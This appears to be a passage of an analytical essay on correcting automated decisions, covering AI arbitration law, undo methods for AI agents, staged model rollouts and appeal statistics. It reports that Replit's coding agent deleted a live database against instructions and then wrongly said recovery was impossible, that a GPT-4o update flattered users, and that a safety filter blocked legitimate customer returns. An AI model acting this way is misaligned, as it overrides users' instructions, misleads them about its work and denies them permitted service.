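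The words "not solely" also limit automation less than they may seem to, because software can still sort the complaints, summarise them and recommend an answer, as long as staff supervise the decisions. A reviewer who reads the complaint and the original post can correct more mistakes than one who sees only the software's summary. Finland's customs rule is clearer because it names the person responsible for a refusal and leaves only favourable answers to the software.

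### Arbitrators in California

Errors are much harder to correct in arbitration than in public administration. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes the law professor David Horton, who explains that US federal law lets courts overturn an award only for reasons such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. Courts generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning, and Horton doubts that one invented legal citation would be enough to overturn an award. This is a good reason to have a human review an award before it takes effect.

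The American Arbitration Association (AAA) uses its AI Arbitrator to draft decisions, but a human arbitrator must review and sign each draft before the decision takes effect. Even with this step, the association estimates that the service cuts the time for a small construction case without witnesses from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to the Daily Journal's *AI in ADR*.

Even this arrangement may be unlawful in California under Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual timetable. ComplexDiscovery reports that under the law an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. An arbitrator also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment.

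Whether the AI Arbitrator breaks this rule depends on what counts as delegating. The software analyses the evidence and proposes who should win, which seems to be part of making the decision. The AAA could answer that the human arbitrator makes the whole decision and uses the draft as a judge uses a clerk's memo. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), written at an earlier stage of the legislation, concluded that the bill would keep the AI Arbitrator out of arbitrations based in California. The Daily Journal said the service would become "virtually unusable" there. The final law kept the ban on delegating any part of the decision, so these warnings may still apply.

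The bill's history makes it harder to tell what the legislature was trying to protect. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), earlier versions would have required arbitrators to take responsibility for every aspect of an award, whatever AI tools they used, and judges to disclose their use of AI. The final summary mentions neither duty. ComplexDiscovery points out that the bill also does not specify what happens to an award if an arbitrator breaks the rule. A losing party would probably argue that the arbitrator had exceeded their powers, and a court would have to decide whether to set the award aside on that ground.

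The ban makes more sense for final awards, which a court can seldom correct, than for interim awards that an arbitrator or court can later reconsider in full, as under the roofing clause. A narrower law could have allowed AI to draft interim awards as long as the losing party could get a fresh hearing.

### A judge's proposal for an AI referee

Courts have a stronger system for correcting decisions than arbitrators do, and a California judge has suggested using it. In *The agentic referee*, Schwartz (2026) proposes that parties to a lawsuit could agree to let AI suggest rulings on their discovery disputes, which are arguments about what evidence each side must hand over. In the department where Schwartz recently presided, the first available hearing date was more than four months away.

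The AI would receive the same papers as a judge and could not look for facts elsewhere. It would apply the law to each request and objection and send both sides the same proposal, with reasons. Either side could object to any part of it. A judge would then decide the disputed points without deferring to the AI. Schwartz expects that a judge who would otherwise face dozens or even hundreds of small disputes might receive only a handful.

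Under this proposal, a suggested ruling doesn't settle the point if a party objects, whereas a decision under the roofing clause stays in force despite an objection. The AI referee's ruling is therefore closer to a draft that takes effect if nobody objects. This limits the harm from errors that a party notices, but not from errors that both sides miss or that cost less than the lawyer's time needed to object. It also doesn't protect outsiders, such as an employee whose personal records the two companies agree to exchange.

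Schwartz's limits on the proposal address some of these problems. Both parties must have lawyers and be roughly equal in ability, so that each can check the AI's work. A person would still decide severe sanctions, such as ending the case. These limits make the right to object more useful, but they exclude the people who most need a cheaper and quicker court.

The proposal may conflict with California's court rules, which require judges to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material. If a judge had to check every suggested ruling before the parties saw it, most of the time savings would be lost. Schwartz argues that testing the system beforehand, letting both sides look for errors and having a judge decide objections could together count as reasonable steps. This is plausible for disputes between two well-funded companies, whose lawyers will read the suggested ruling closely. As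 of September 2026, the proposal was only a suggestion, and Senate Bill 574 requires California's Judicial Council to revisit its standard on judges' use of AI.

California therefore treats the two schemes somewhat unevenly. The new law may forbid a process in which a human arbitrator checks every award, while the rules for judges might permit one in which a judge checks only the rulings that someone disputes. The stronger right to judicial review may justify some of this difference, but the legislature did not write that distinction into the ban.

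### Must a responsible person decide?

Some people would object to an AI judge even if it were as accurate as a human one. On this view, a ruling deserves obedience partly because someone has listened to both sides, exercised judgment and accepted responsibility for the result. Unlike software, a person can answer for a careless or biased ruling and lose their position over it.

California's ethics code for judges lets a judge consult others but not "abrogate the responsibility personally to decide the matter". Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but Mabkhout is concerned that it does not address people's tendency to trust a computer's answer. If the official simply accepts the software's recommendation, the official is responsible in name only, and nobody has exercised judgment.

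Defenders of automated decisions can reply that the parties consented. Schwartz notes that Californians can already agree to have their dispute decided by a private referee, who has more power than the proposed AI would have. If two companies may give up a judge's decision altogether, it is hard to see why they should not be allowed to accept an AI's suggestion and keep the right to a judge. Consent is a good defense if both sides understand the arrangement and could refuse it. But a small subcontractor who must sign a standard contract or lose the job cannot easily refuse, and the defense does not apply to a jobseeker whose benefit depends on a government agency.

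The other reply is that an interim decision leaves the final judgment to a person. This is convincing if the losing side can reach that person quickly and cheaply, but much less so if an interim decision becomes final whenever nobody objects, because most people may then never receive a human judgment.

Finland makes people responsible for the rules instead of for each decision. Finnish law requires authorities to assign official responsibility for an automated procedure, and the KEHA Centre has appointed people to monitor quality and handle errors. The document introducing its procedure names the two officials who presented and approved it. If the software refuses someone because of a bad rule, the authority can change the rule and identify who was responsible for it.

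This works well when people wrote the rules and can explain them, but less well for a credit model learned from data, because the manager who approved the model may not be able to say why it refused a particular applicant. The lender then needs someone who can consider that applicant's evidence, reverse the refusal and take responsibility for the new decision.

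## How can an AI agent's actions be made reversible?

A lender can reverse a refusal by making a new decision, because the refusal exists mainly in the lender's own records. An AI agent acts through software tools, so reversing its decision means repairing whatever it has changed, such as a file, a bank balance or someone else's inbox. Engineers have five main ways to prepare for this, most of them older than AI agents. They can save the earlier state, group changes into a transaction that takes effect completely or not at all, pair each action with another that compensates for it, delay the final step until someone has reviewed it, and limit what one action can affect.

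### Reviewing the result instead of the plan

*GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting language-model agents act first and having people review the result. It is hard to tell what code will do by reading it, and often easier to judge the outcome. But the user must be able to undo the outcome, or know beforehand how bad it could be. The team built GoEx, a program that runs an agent's actions and offers a different kind of undo for each type of action.

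For files, GoEx uses Git, which programmers use to keep earlier versions of their code. The user can restore the files to how they were before the agent's work. Git can't track changes outside its own folder, so GoEx confines the agent to that folder.

For databases, GoEx lets the user choose between two methods. In the first, a language model writes a reverse operation, and GoEx tests it on a small mock database. The change takes effect at once and other people can keep working, but the reverse operation may be wrong. In the second, GoEx makes the change inside a transaction and leaves the transaction open while the user checks the result. The user then either commits the change, which makes it permanent, or rolls it back. The rollback is more reliable than a reverse operation because the database guarantees it, but it works only before the change takes effect. Other users may also have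 to wait for the transaction to finish.

For outside services such as Slack, GoEx looks up a reverse command in a table. If the table has none, the language model writes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model be wrong at most once. One failed reversal is acceptable for a misplaced message but not for the only copy of a contract. Developers who need more certainty can restrict the agent to commands for which they have supplied a reverse.

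Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. For these, GoEx instead limits the possible damage by giving the agent only the passwords and keys that the request seems to need. An agent asked to send a Slack message, for example, doesn't get access to the user's bank account. GoEx identifies the services needed by searching the request for their names, which is a crude method. The paper presents a design and open questions but doesn't measure how often undo succeeds.

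### Compensating in reverse order

Holding a transaction open works for a few seconds, but a person may take hours to review a result. Database engineers met the same problem decades ago, when long transactions held up short ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones that each take effect immediately. If the series can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the ones already completed.

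*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied this pattern to groups of language-model agents. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁.

In one example, agents booking a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne reserve the flight out, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and the flight home, in that order. If they can't get the flight home, they cancel the other bookings in reverse order, starting with the Cologne hotel. The reverse order matters because later bookings depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight.

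Suppose the four cancellations cost $20, $10, $20 and $150. The system has returned to a consistent state, but the traveller has paid $200 and has no trip. This loss is residual harm, and its size depends on the order of the original steps. If the agents had tried to book the flight home first, they would have had nothing to cancel.

The system also needs to store confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines. SagaLLM keeps these outside the language model because models can lose track of earlier facts in a long task. In a March 2025 test, Claude 3.7 had to replan a Thanksgiving dinner after a relative's flight was delayed. Its new plan left the oven unattended, although the instructions required someone to stay home while the turkey cooked. This failure supports keeping records outside the model, but the test involved only scheduling, so it provides little evidence of how well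 compensation works with real hotels and airlines.

### Undoing a failed repair and trying again

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measured how much undo helps. Their agents repair faults in cloud computing systems. Before each attempt, the software records the system's state. An agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the software compares a severity score from before and after:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × breaches of service agreements + w₃ × lost capacity

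The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the score is no higher than before, the change stays. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands one at a time, starting with the last. In one example, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the upgrade stays. A faulty upgrade raises the score from 15 to 30, so the undo agent reverses it and the score returns to 15.

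Rolling back an agent's work is possible only if every command can be undone. STRATUS therefore turns a file deletion into a move to a backup volume, and rejects destructive commands that it can't convert. It also lets only one agent change the system at a time.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 69.2 per cent of the repair problems on one benchmark and 50.0 per cent on another. The best competing agents solved 46.2 and 9.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of STRATUS and repeated the first benchmark, which had 13 problems. The agents solved two problems with a single attempt, three with several attempts but no undo, and nine with several attempts and undo. Without undo, failed repairs had left the system under repair in a worse state for the next attempt.

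GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, and 13 problems is a small sample, but the difference between three and nine is large. The second benchmark is less convincing because in eight of its problems, the agents succeeded by restarting the failed components, which made the artificial fault disappear. A restart wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

Chen and colleagues also prove that severity never rises above its starting level, but the proof covers only the states before and after each attempt. While the faulty upgrade is running, severity reaches 30 and customers may lose service. The proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which the team admits is difficult when an action affects application data or outside services. The score covers only three kinds of harm, so if a repair deleted customers' orders without setting off an alert, the score could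 fall and the software would keep the change.

There is little evidence from real use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found that evidence for rollback and related practices came mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

### Actions that the agent doesn't know it took

An agent can also do harm by repeating an action that has already worked. Suppose it charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error, tries again and charges the customer twice.

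*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on 12 simulated business tasks. Without faults, the models completed about 79 per cent of runs. When a confirmation went missing and the software simply retried, they recovered in 21 per cent of the runs they could otherwise complete.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. If the same label arrives twice, the server doesn't carry out the request again. Adding keys raised recovery only to 33 per cent, because just three of the 12 services supported them. When Sah and colleagues made every service support them, recovery rose to 97 per cent and the duplicates disappeared. The agent can't supply this protection alone, so a company that wants its agent to retry payments safely has to check whether the payment service supports the keys.

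Keys don't help with a change that stops halfway. On four tasks with several internal steps, neither retrying nor using keys led to any recoveries. Checking the current state before retrying raised the recovery rate to 26 per cent, but all the recoveries were on one task. In the other three, the check missed part of the change or the agent had no way to repair it. These tests used simulated services and one fault at a time, so recovery may be harder in practice.

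### Blocking actions that have no undo

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to undo an agent's action before the agent takes it. The program assembles a sequence of undo steps from a handwritten list of which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. It scores each step between 0 and 1, gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, and blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. A sequence with steps scored 0.99 and 0.81 would pass, but one step that nothing can reverse would bring the score to zero.

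The team tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped four of the weaker models with airline bookings but often made results worse in the shop, where one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request. A customer who returns a coat wants a lasting change, so being unable to undo the return isn't a good enough reason to refuse it.

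Even the airline gains may have come from stopping weak models from acting, rather than from judging reversibility. In a separate test, a version that accepted only exact reversals blocked almost every change, because the airline list contained no such reversals. It improved the score by 0.087, about the same as the full version's 0.080. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this possible explanation, and add that task scores don't measure how much harm the program prevented.

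### Sorting actions into classes

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's actions into four classes. It uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can bring about an acceptable result. Irreversible actions can't be remedied without unreasonable effort or expense.

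Zhai, Li and Wang use the classes to handle users who change their minds while the agent is working. Their method goes back only as far as the first hard-to-undo action that conflicts with the new instruction. In tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting over, and the agent threw away about one-fifteenth as much finished work. No planning method can avoid the consequences of an action that has already happened, so Zhai, Li and Wang recommend giving agents better tools and leaving irreversible steps until late.

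*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each. The paper applies the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to software.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
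| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation possible | Never act alone | 115 |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Of the 203 tools that can change something, Waghmare and Sufi put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. These are counts of available tools, so they don't show how often agents use each kind.

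Sufi then gave 148 ratings to a sample of the tools. Only 75 matched the original list, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The ratings matched for 30 of 34 irreversible tools, but of the 31 tools listed as restorable, Sufi rated only one as restorable. Disagreement was therefore greatest in the restorable class, where an agent may change something first and tell a person afterwards. It came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it.

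Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, because an AI system proposed most of the ratings and Sufi, a co-author, approved them in batches. They call for independent raters who haven't seen any suggestions.

The classes also didn't reduce the number of approvals. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. But in 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the harmful action was identifiable, their rules would have stopped all of them for approval, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. Catching the other 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak of data the agent had read earlier.

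### When undo erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tried common ways of undoing an agent's work. In one test, an agent edited a text file, and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit also erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test.

Two safer methods avoided the loss. One did not restore the file if anyone had changed it since the agent did. The other merged the versions, which removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits affected the same line, the merge also left the file unchanged, so a person would have had to resolve the conflict.

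In a database test, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the new row. A check that only compared the database before and after would have shown a perfect recovery. In a third test, a contributor saved a change in Git after the agent saved its own. The undo command removed the contributor's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

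The delay before a correction affects both how much harm builds up and whether the action can be undone at all. A minute after an agent edits a file, its software can restore the file exactly. By the end of the week, five people may have worked on the file, and someone has to decide which changes to keep. A reviewer who checks actions weekly shouldn't rely on a recovery method that was tested only on files nobody else had changed.

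The tests used small artificial examples chosen to probe particular methods, and none had two people writing at the same time. The tests show that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that the existence of an undo command is "an insufficient justification for autonomy".

### Limiting what one action can touch

Limits on an agent's access still work when its actions can't be undone. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a design in which agents can repair a service only through seven types of operation. A separate program checks each plan's scope and looks for conflicts before running it. An agent may still choose a bad repair, but it can't do anything outside the seven types.

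*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small trial with agents that configure computer networks, also suggests limits of this kind. Better tools helped the agents succeed more often but didn't change how often they damaged something else. The network contained the damage by keeping each customer's traffic separate. The trial included as few as four runs per setting, so this is weak evidence.

In July 2025, there was no such barrier when the coding agent of Replit, a company that also hosts its users' apps, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

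The backup existed, but a user who believed what the agent said would have lost the records. Recovery instructions should therefore come from a source other than the agent that caused the damage, and the agent shouldn't have permission to delete backups. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically keep live databases separate from development databases. Had they been separate, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

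### One task with three actions

Suppose a company asks an agent to arrange a dinner for 40 clients. The agent has to enter the cost in a private budget file, pay a restaurant a refundable deposit of $300 and email the details to the clients. Each action needs different safeguards before the agent can take it without pre-approval.

A file edit is the easiest action to make reversible. Before the agent changes anything, the software must save a copy of the file and confirm that the copy exists. It must keep that copy until someone has reviewed the edit, and the undo method must check for later edits. The file must also be private, and no other program should act on its contents, for example by paying every invoice listed in it. If these conditions are met, the agent can edit the file and notify the file's owner.

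Before an AI agent pays a $300 restaurant deposit, it needs an approved budget, a known refund policy and a payment service that recognises idempotency keys. The agent should also store the receipt and the refund deadline. If the restaurant keeps $30 of a cancelled deposit until Friday and all of it afterwards, a mistake costs $30 when someone reviews the payment on Thursday and $300 when they review it on Monday. The company should therefore review the payment before the deadline or treat the full $300 as the possible loss. It should also limit total spending, since 20 such deposits would put $6,000 at risk.

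The email is the hardest to classify. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible, because nobody can make the recipients forget what they read. Each description fits some emails. A second message can correct the wrong starting time, but it can't take back a confidential price list attached by mistake.

An email that the agent writes freely should therefore need approval before it is sent. The company could reasonably drop this requirement for a fixed invitation that has no attachments and goes only to approved recipients, if the agent fills in only the date, time and place. A correction could then fix the likely mistakes. Waghmare and Sufi's rules would still require approval, because they don't let a company lower the class of anything that discloses information to outsiders. That seems too strict for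 a dinner invitation, though it's a sensible default for a tool that can send any text to anyone.

The company could also hold the email in an outbox for an hour, another form of delayed commitment. This helps only if someone reads it during that hour.

Suppose an agent has to update a budget file, pay to book a table, and email invitations to 40 clients. It should send the email last, so that if the payment fails, the software can restore the budget file and no client needs to know. If the agent sends the email first and the payment fails, the clients will have invitations to a table that isn't booked.

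### Releasing a new system in stages

Developers can also limit the harm from a faulty new model by releasing it gradually. They usually begin with shadow running, in which the new version processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. They compare its decisions with those of the old version and investigate the differences. This can reveal many errors without hurting anyone, but it can't show how people would respond to the new decisions.

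Next, the new version decides a small share of cases, and the developers expand that share in steps if the results are good. Beforehand, they should set rollback triggers, which are results that will make them return to the old version. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch may excuse a bad result.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, while a new version would get 5 per cent wrong. Switching completely would cause 300 more mistakes a day, while giving the new version 1 per cent of cases would cause three more. After ten days of the smaller trial, the company would expect to find about 50 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 20, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The trial would have caused about 30 extra mistakes by then.

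The calculation assumes that someone checks the 1,000 cases. Small trials also miss rare errors. If the new version makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a trial with 100 cases a day would take 100 days, on average, to produce one.

Returning to an agent's old version stops new mistakes but doesn't correct the earlier ones. The company should record which version made each decision so that staff can find and review the cases the faulty version handled.

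Triggers also have to measure the right thing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to the company, its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release.

The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April as a quick remedy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked, but it couldn't undo decisions users had already made after reading the flattering answers.

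The small trial had not prevented the release because people often like being flattered, and their reactions made the update look like an improvement. OpenAI's checks before release also included no specific test for flattery. The company later said it would add such tests, let volunteers try some models earlier, and hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour even when the measured results looked good.

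## How often are wrong decisions challenged and reversed?

A technical way to undo an error helps only if someone finds the error and a reviewer agrees to correct it. Three large datasets give some idea of how often this happens. They cover treatment that American health insurers refused, posts and accounts that online platforms restricted in the European Union, and construction disputes in the UK. AI plays a large part in the platforms' decisions and an unknown part in the insurers', while human adjudicators decide the construction disputes. None of the datasets separates AI's mistakes from people's, so they are better evidence of how people use appeals than of how accurate AI is.

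### Denials by Medicare Advantage insurers

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In 2024 about 33 million of them belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Nearly all members need the insurer's permission, called prior authorization, for some expensive care, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility. A denial takes effect at once, and unless the insurer reverses it, the patient has to pay for the care or go without.

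KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed the decisions that Medicare Advantage insurers must report to the government. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of these (about 380,000).

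Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the reports don't show which denials AI made or influenced. A bill before Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny using AI.

A later analysis, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), gives a reversal rate of 67 per cent for 2025. This figure and the earlier, much higher one measure different things, so the gap between them may not reflect a real fall. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, which have 69 per cent of members. It may also include later appeals to outside reviewers. Insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its membership.

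The weighting alone can make a large difference to the average reversal rate. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One reverses its decision in 90 per cent of 1,000 appeals, and the other does so in 40 per cent of 9,000. The average weighted by membership is 65 per cent, although only 45 per cent of all the appeals succeeded.

Reversal rates also depend on whether anyone outside the insurer reviews failed appeals. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds. The other two markets that KFF studied have no automatic outside review, and insurers there overturned 47 and 43 per cent of appealed denials. The health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers review first appeals more carefully because they know an outsider may check their decisions. A high reversal rate can therefore partly reflect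 careful review.

### From reversals to an error rate

People appealed 11.5 per cent of denials, and insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials appealed, or about 9.3 per cent of all denials. The true share of wrong denials could be close to this or far higher, because people choose which denials to appeal.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work out what a count of reversals can prove. They work at Meta and write about removed posts, but the reasoning applies to any decision that people can appeal. Let R be the number of reversals, F the number of wrong decisions, and ε the share of reversals that did not correct a real error. Then

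F ≥ (1 − ε)R

An uncontested error adds to F but not to R. Selective appeals can therefore make the minimum much lower than the true value, but not higher.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, aims to get no more than 3 per cent of them wrong, and later reverses 47,000 removals. The target allows 30,000 errors, so the platform has missed it unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals did not correct an error (1 − 30,000 ÷ 47,000). This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how many people didn't challenge a removal. It does assume that the reviewer judged the same evidence by the same standard as the first decision-maker. If a reviewer reverses a decision because of new evidence, Agarwal and colleagues treat the result as a new decision, not as proof of an earlier mistake.

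Some Medicare requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If half of the reversals depended on documents that the insurer hadn't seen before, the minimum error rate would fall from 9.3 to about 4.6 per cent.

The appeal figures provide almost no information about the maximum. The table shows results for different shares of wrong denials among those not appealed, assuming that every reversal corrected a real error and that every denial the insurer upheld was right.

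| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All denials that were wrong | Wrong denials that insurers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 100% |
| 5% | 13.7% | 68% |
| 20% | 27.0% | 34% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% |

The last row applies if the people who appealed had cases no better than everyone else's. This is unlikely, since doctors appeal more often when the insurer has plainly made a mistake. But the appeal figures don't show how strong this effect is. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed only 1.5 per cent of denials for medical equipment in 2022 and won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. They appealed 19.6 per cent of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3 per cent. This is what one would expect if only people with strong cases appeal over equipment. Yet members of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans also appealed only 1.6 per cent of denials in 2024, and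 they won 51 per cent of those appeals, the lowest rate for any large insurer.

A random sample avoids the problem, because nobody chooses which denials go into it. In April 2022 the inspector general published an audit that used one. Reviewers, including doctors, examined 250 denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued during one week in June 2019. The inspector general estimated that 13 per cent of the denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. In some cases the insurer had asked for more documents when it already had enough. Given the sample size, the true rate for those insurers was probably between 9 and 17 per cent, which is much closer to the figures at the top of the table than to those at the bottom.

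The audit also allows a rough estimate of how often insurers correct wrong denials. In 2019 people appealed 7.5 per cent of denials, and insurers overturned slightly more than 80 per cent of those, or about 6 per cent of all denials. If 13 per cent of denials were wrong and every reversal corrected an error, insurers corrected a little under half of their wrong denials. If half of the reversals depended on new documents, they corrected less than a quarter. In the earlier example of benefit suspensions, acting first made sense only if the agency corrected at least about 57 per cent of its errors.

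The 13 per cent may not hold for later years. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, which should have prevented some wrong denials. They probably also rely more on AI now, which could have raised or lowered the error rate.

### Complaints about online platforms in the EU

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions under the Digital Services Act in two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million.

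The announcement doesn't give the total number of decisions, so it doesn't provide a challenge rate. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which platforms must report each decision, showed about 3.8 billion decisions over 180 days in 2026, 43 per cent of them fully automated. At that pace, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years, so 165 million complaints would mean that about 1 per cent were challenged.

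This estimate is very rough because the periods don't match and most of the decisions are unlike the ones people usually have in mind. Maynard notes in *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly* that a few marketplaces dominate the database, and that Google Shopping alone can remove hundreds of millions of product listings in a month. A challenge rate for all platforms together therefore mostly reflects how often shops complain about removed listings.

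Figures for single platforms are more useful. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts the decisions of eight large social platforms in the second half of 2025, and *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* (Maynard) counts the complaints in the same period. The platforms gave different totals in the database and in their own reports, so the challenge rate still depends on which official source is used.

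| Platform | Complaints | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report | Challenge rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 169 million | 259 million | 6–9% | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 52 million | 78 million | 9–14% | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 2.5 million | 20 million | 0.7–5% | 11.8% |

The totals from the reports leave out a few decisions that began with a user's report. Some of the complaints concerned decisions made before July.

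YouTube users complained at least as often as TikTok users but won about a fifth as often. This could mean that YouTube made fewer mistakes, received more baseless complaints or was less willing to reverse its decisions. Across the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes, Maynard found a reversal rate of 39.1 per cent. The rate was above 90 per cent at the clothing retailer SHEIN and at Google Shopping.

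The automated share is also uncertain, and the database's figure of 43 per cent is probably too low for social media. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their own reports described extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it usually acted on the day the content appeared. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million decisions from late 2023 and early 2024 and found that platforms enforced the vast majority automatically.

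TikTok's figures come closest to a reversal rate for AI decisions, but they don't provide one. About 15 million decisions, or 9 per cent, were not fully automated. TikTok reversed about 7 million decisions overall, so in principle a person could have taken part in every decision that was reversed.

The method of Agarwal and colleagues allows a rough check of TikTok's claims. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6 per cent for its automated moderation, which means that 2.4 per cent of the removals were wrong. On the larger total of 259 million decisions, this would be 6.2 million errors, fewer than the 7.1 million reversals. The figures are consistent if more than about 13 per cent of the reversals didn't correct real errors, for instance because the user supplied new evidence. On the smaller total, that share would have to be above 43 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues would first respond to such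 a conflict by checking whether the two sets of records cover the same decisions. The conflict doesn't yet prove that TikTok's system is less accurate than the company reported.

### When the platform withholds the evidence

Users can also take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body, but very few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, compared with the tens of millions of complaints that platforms handled themselves. Platforms lost 85.5 per cent of the disputes that reached a decision.

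Platforms' failure to send the disputed content probably explains much of this figure. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed content and may decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days. According to the centre's *Transparency Report*, it made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and 72 per cent of them were defaults. When its staff could review the content, they overturned 59 per cent of the platforms' decisions. With the defaults included, the overturn rate would be 88 per cent.

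The problem was worst for people who had lost their accounts. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. In some cases, platforms said they couldn't find the content. Across all platforms, reviewers who did see the content overturned only 35 per cent of suspensions. Many of the people who won by default might therefore have lost a proper review.

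Winning a dispute may also change nothing, because the centre's decisions don't bind the platforms. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 disputes about content that platforms had left up. The centre overturned 68 per cent of the platforms' decisions, but knew of only a handful of cases in which the platform had carried out its ruling. Overturned decisions count towards the centre's reversal rate whether or not the platform complies.

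Even users who won had to wait, because the centre took 65 days on average to decide. A Czech photographer who contested the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025 got the picture back on Facebook in March.

### Construction disputes in the UK

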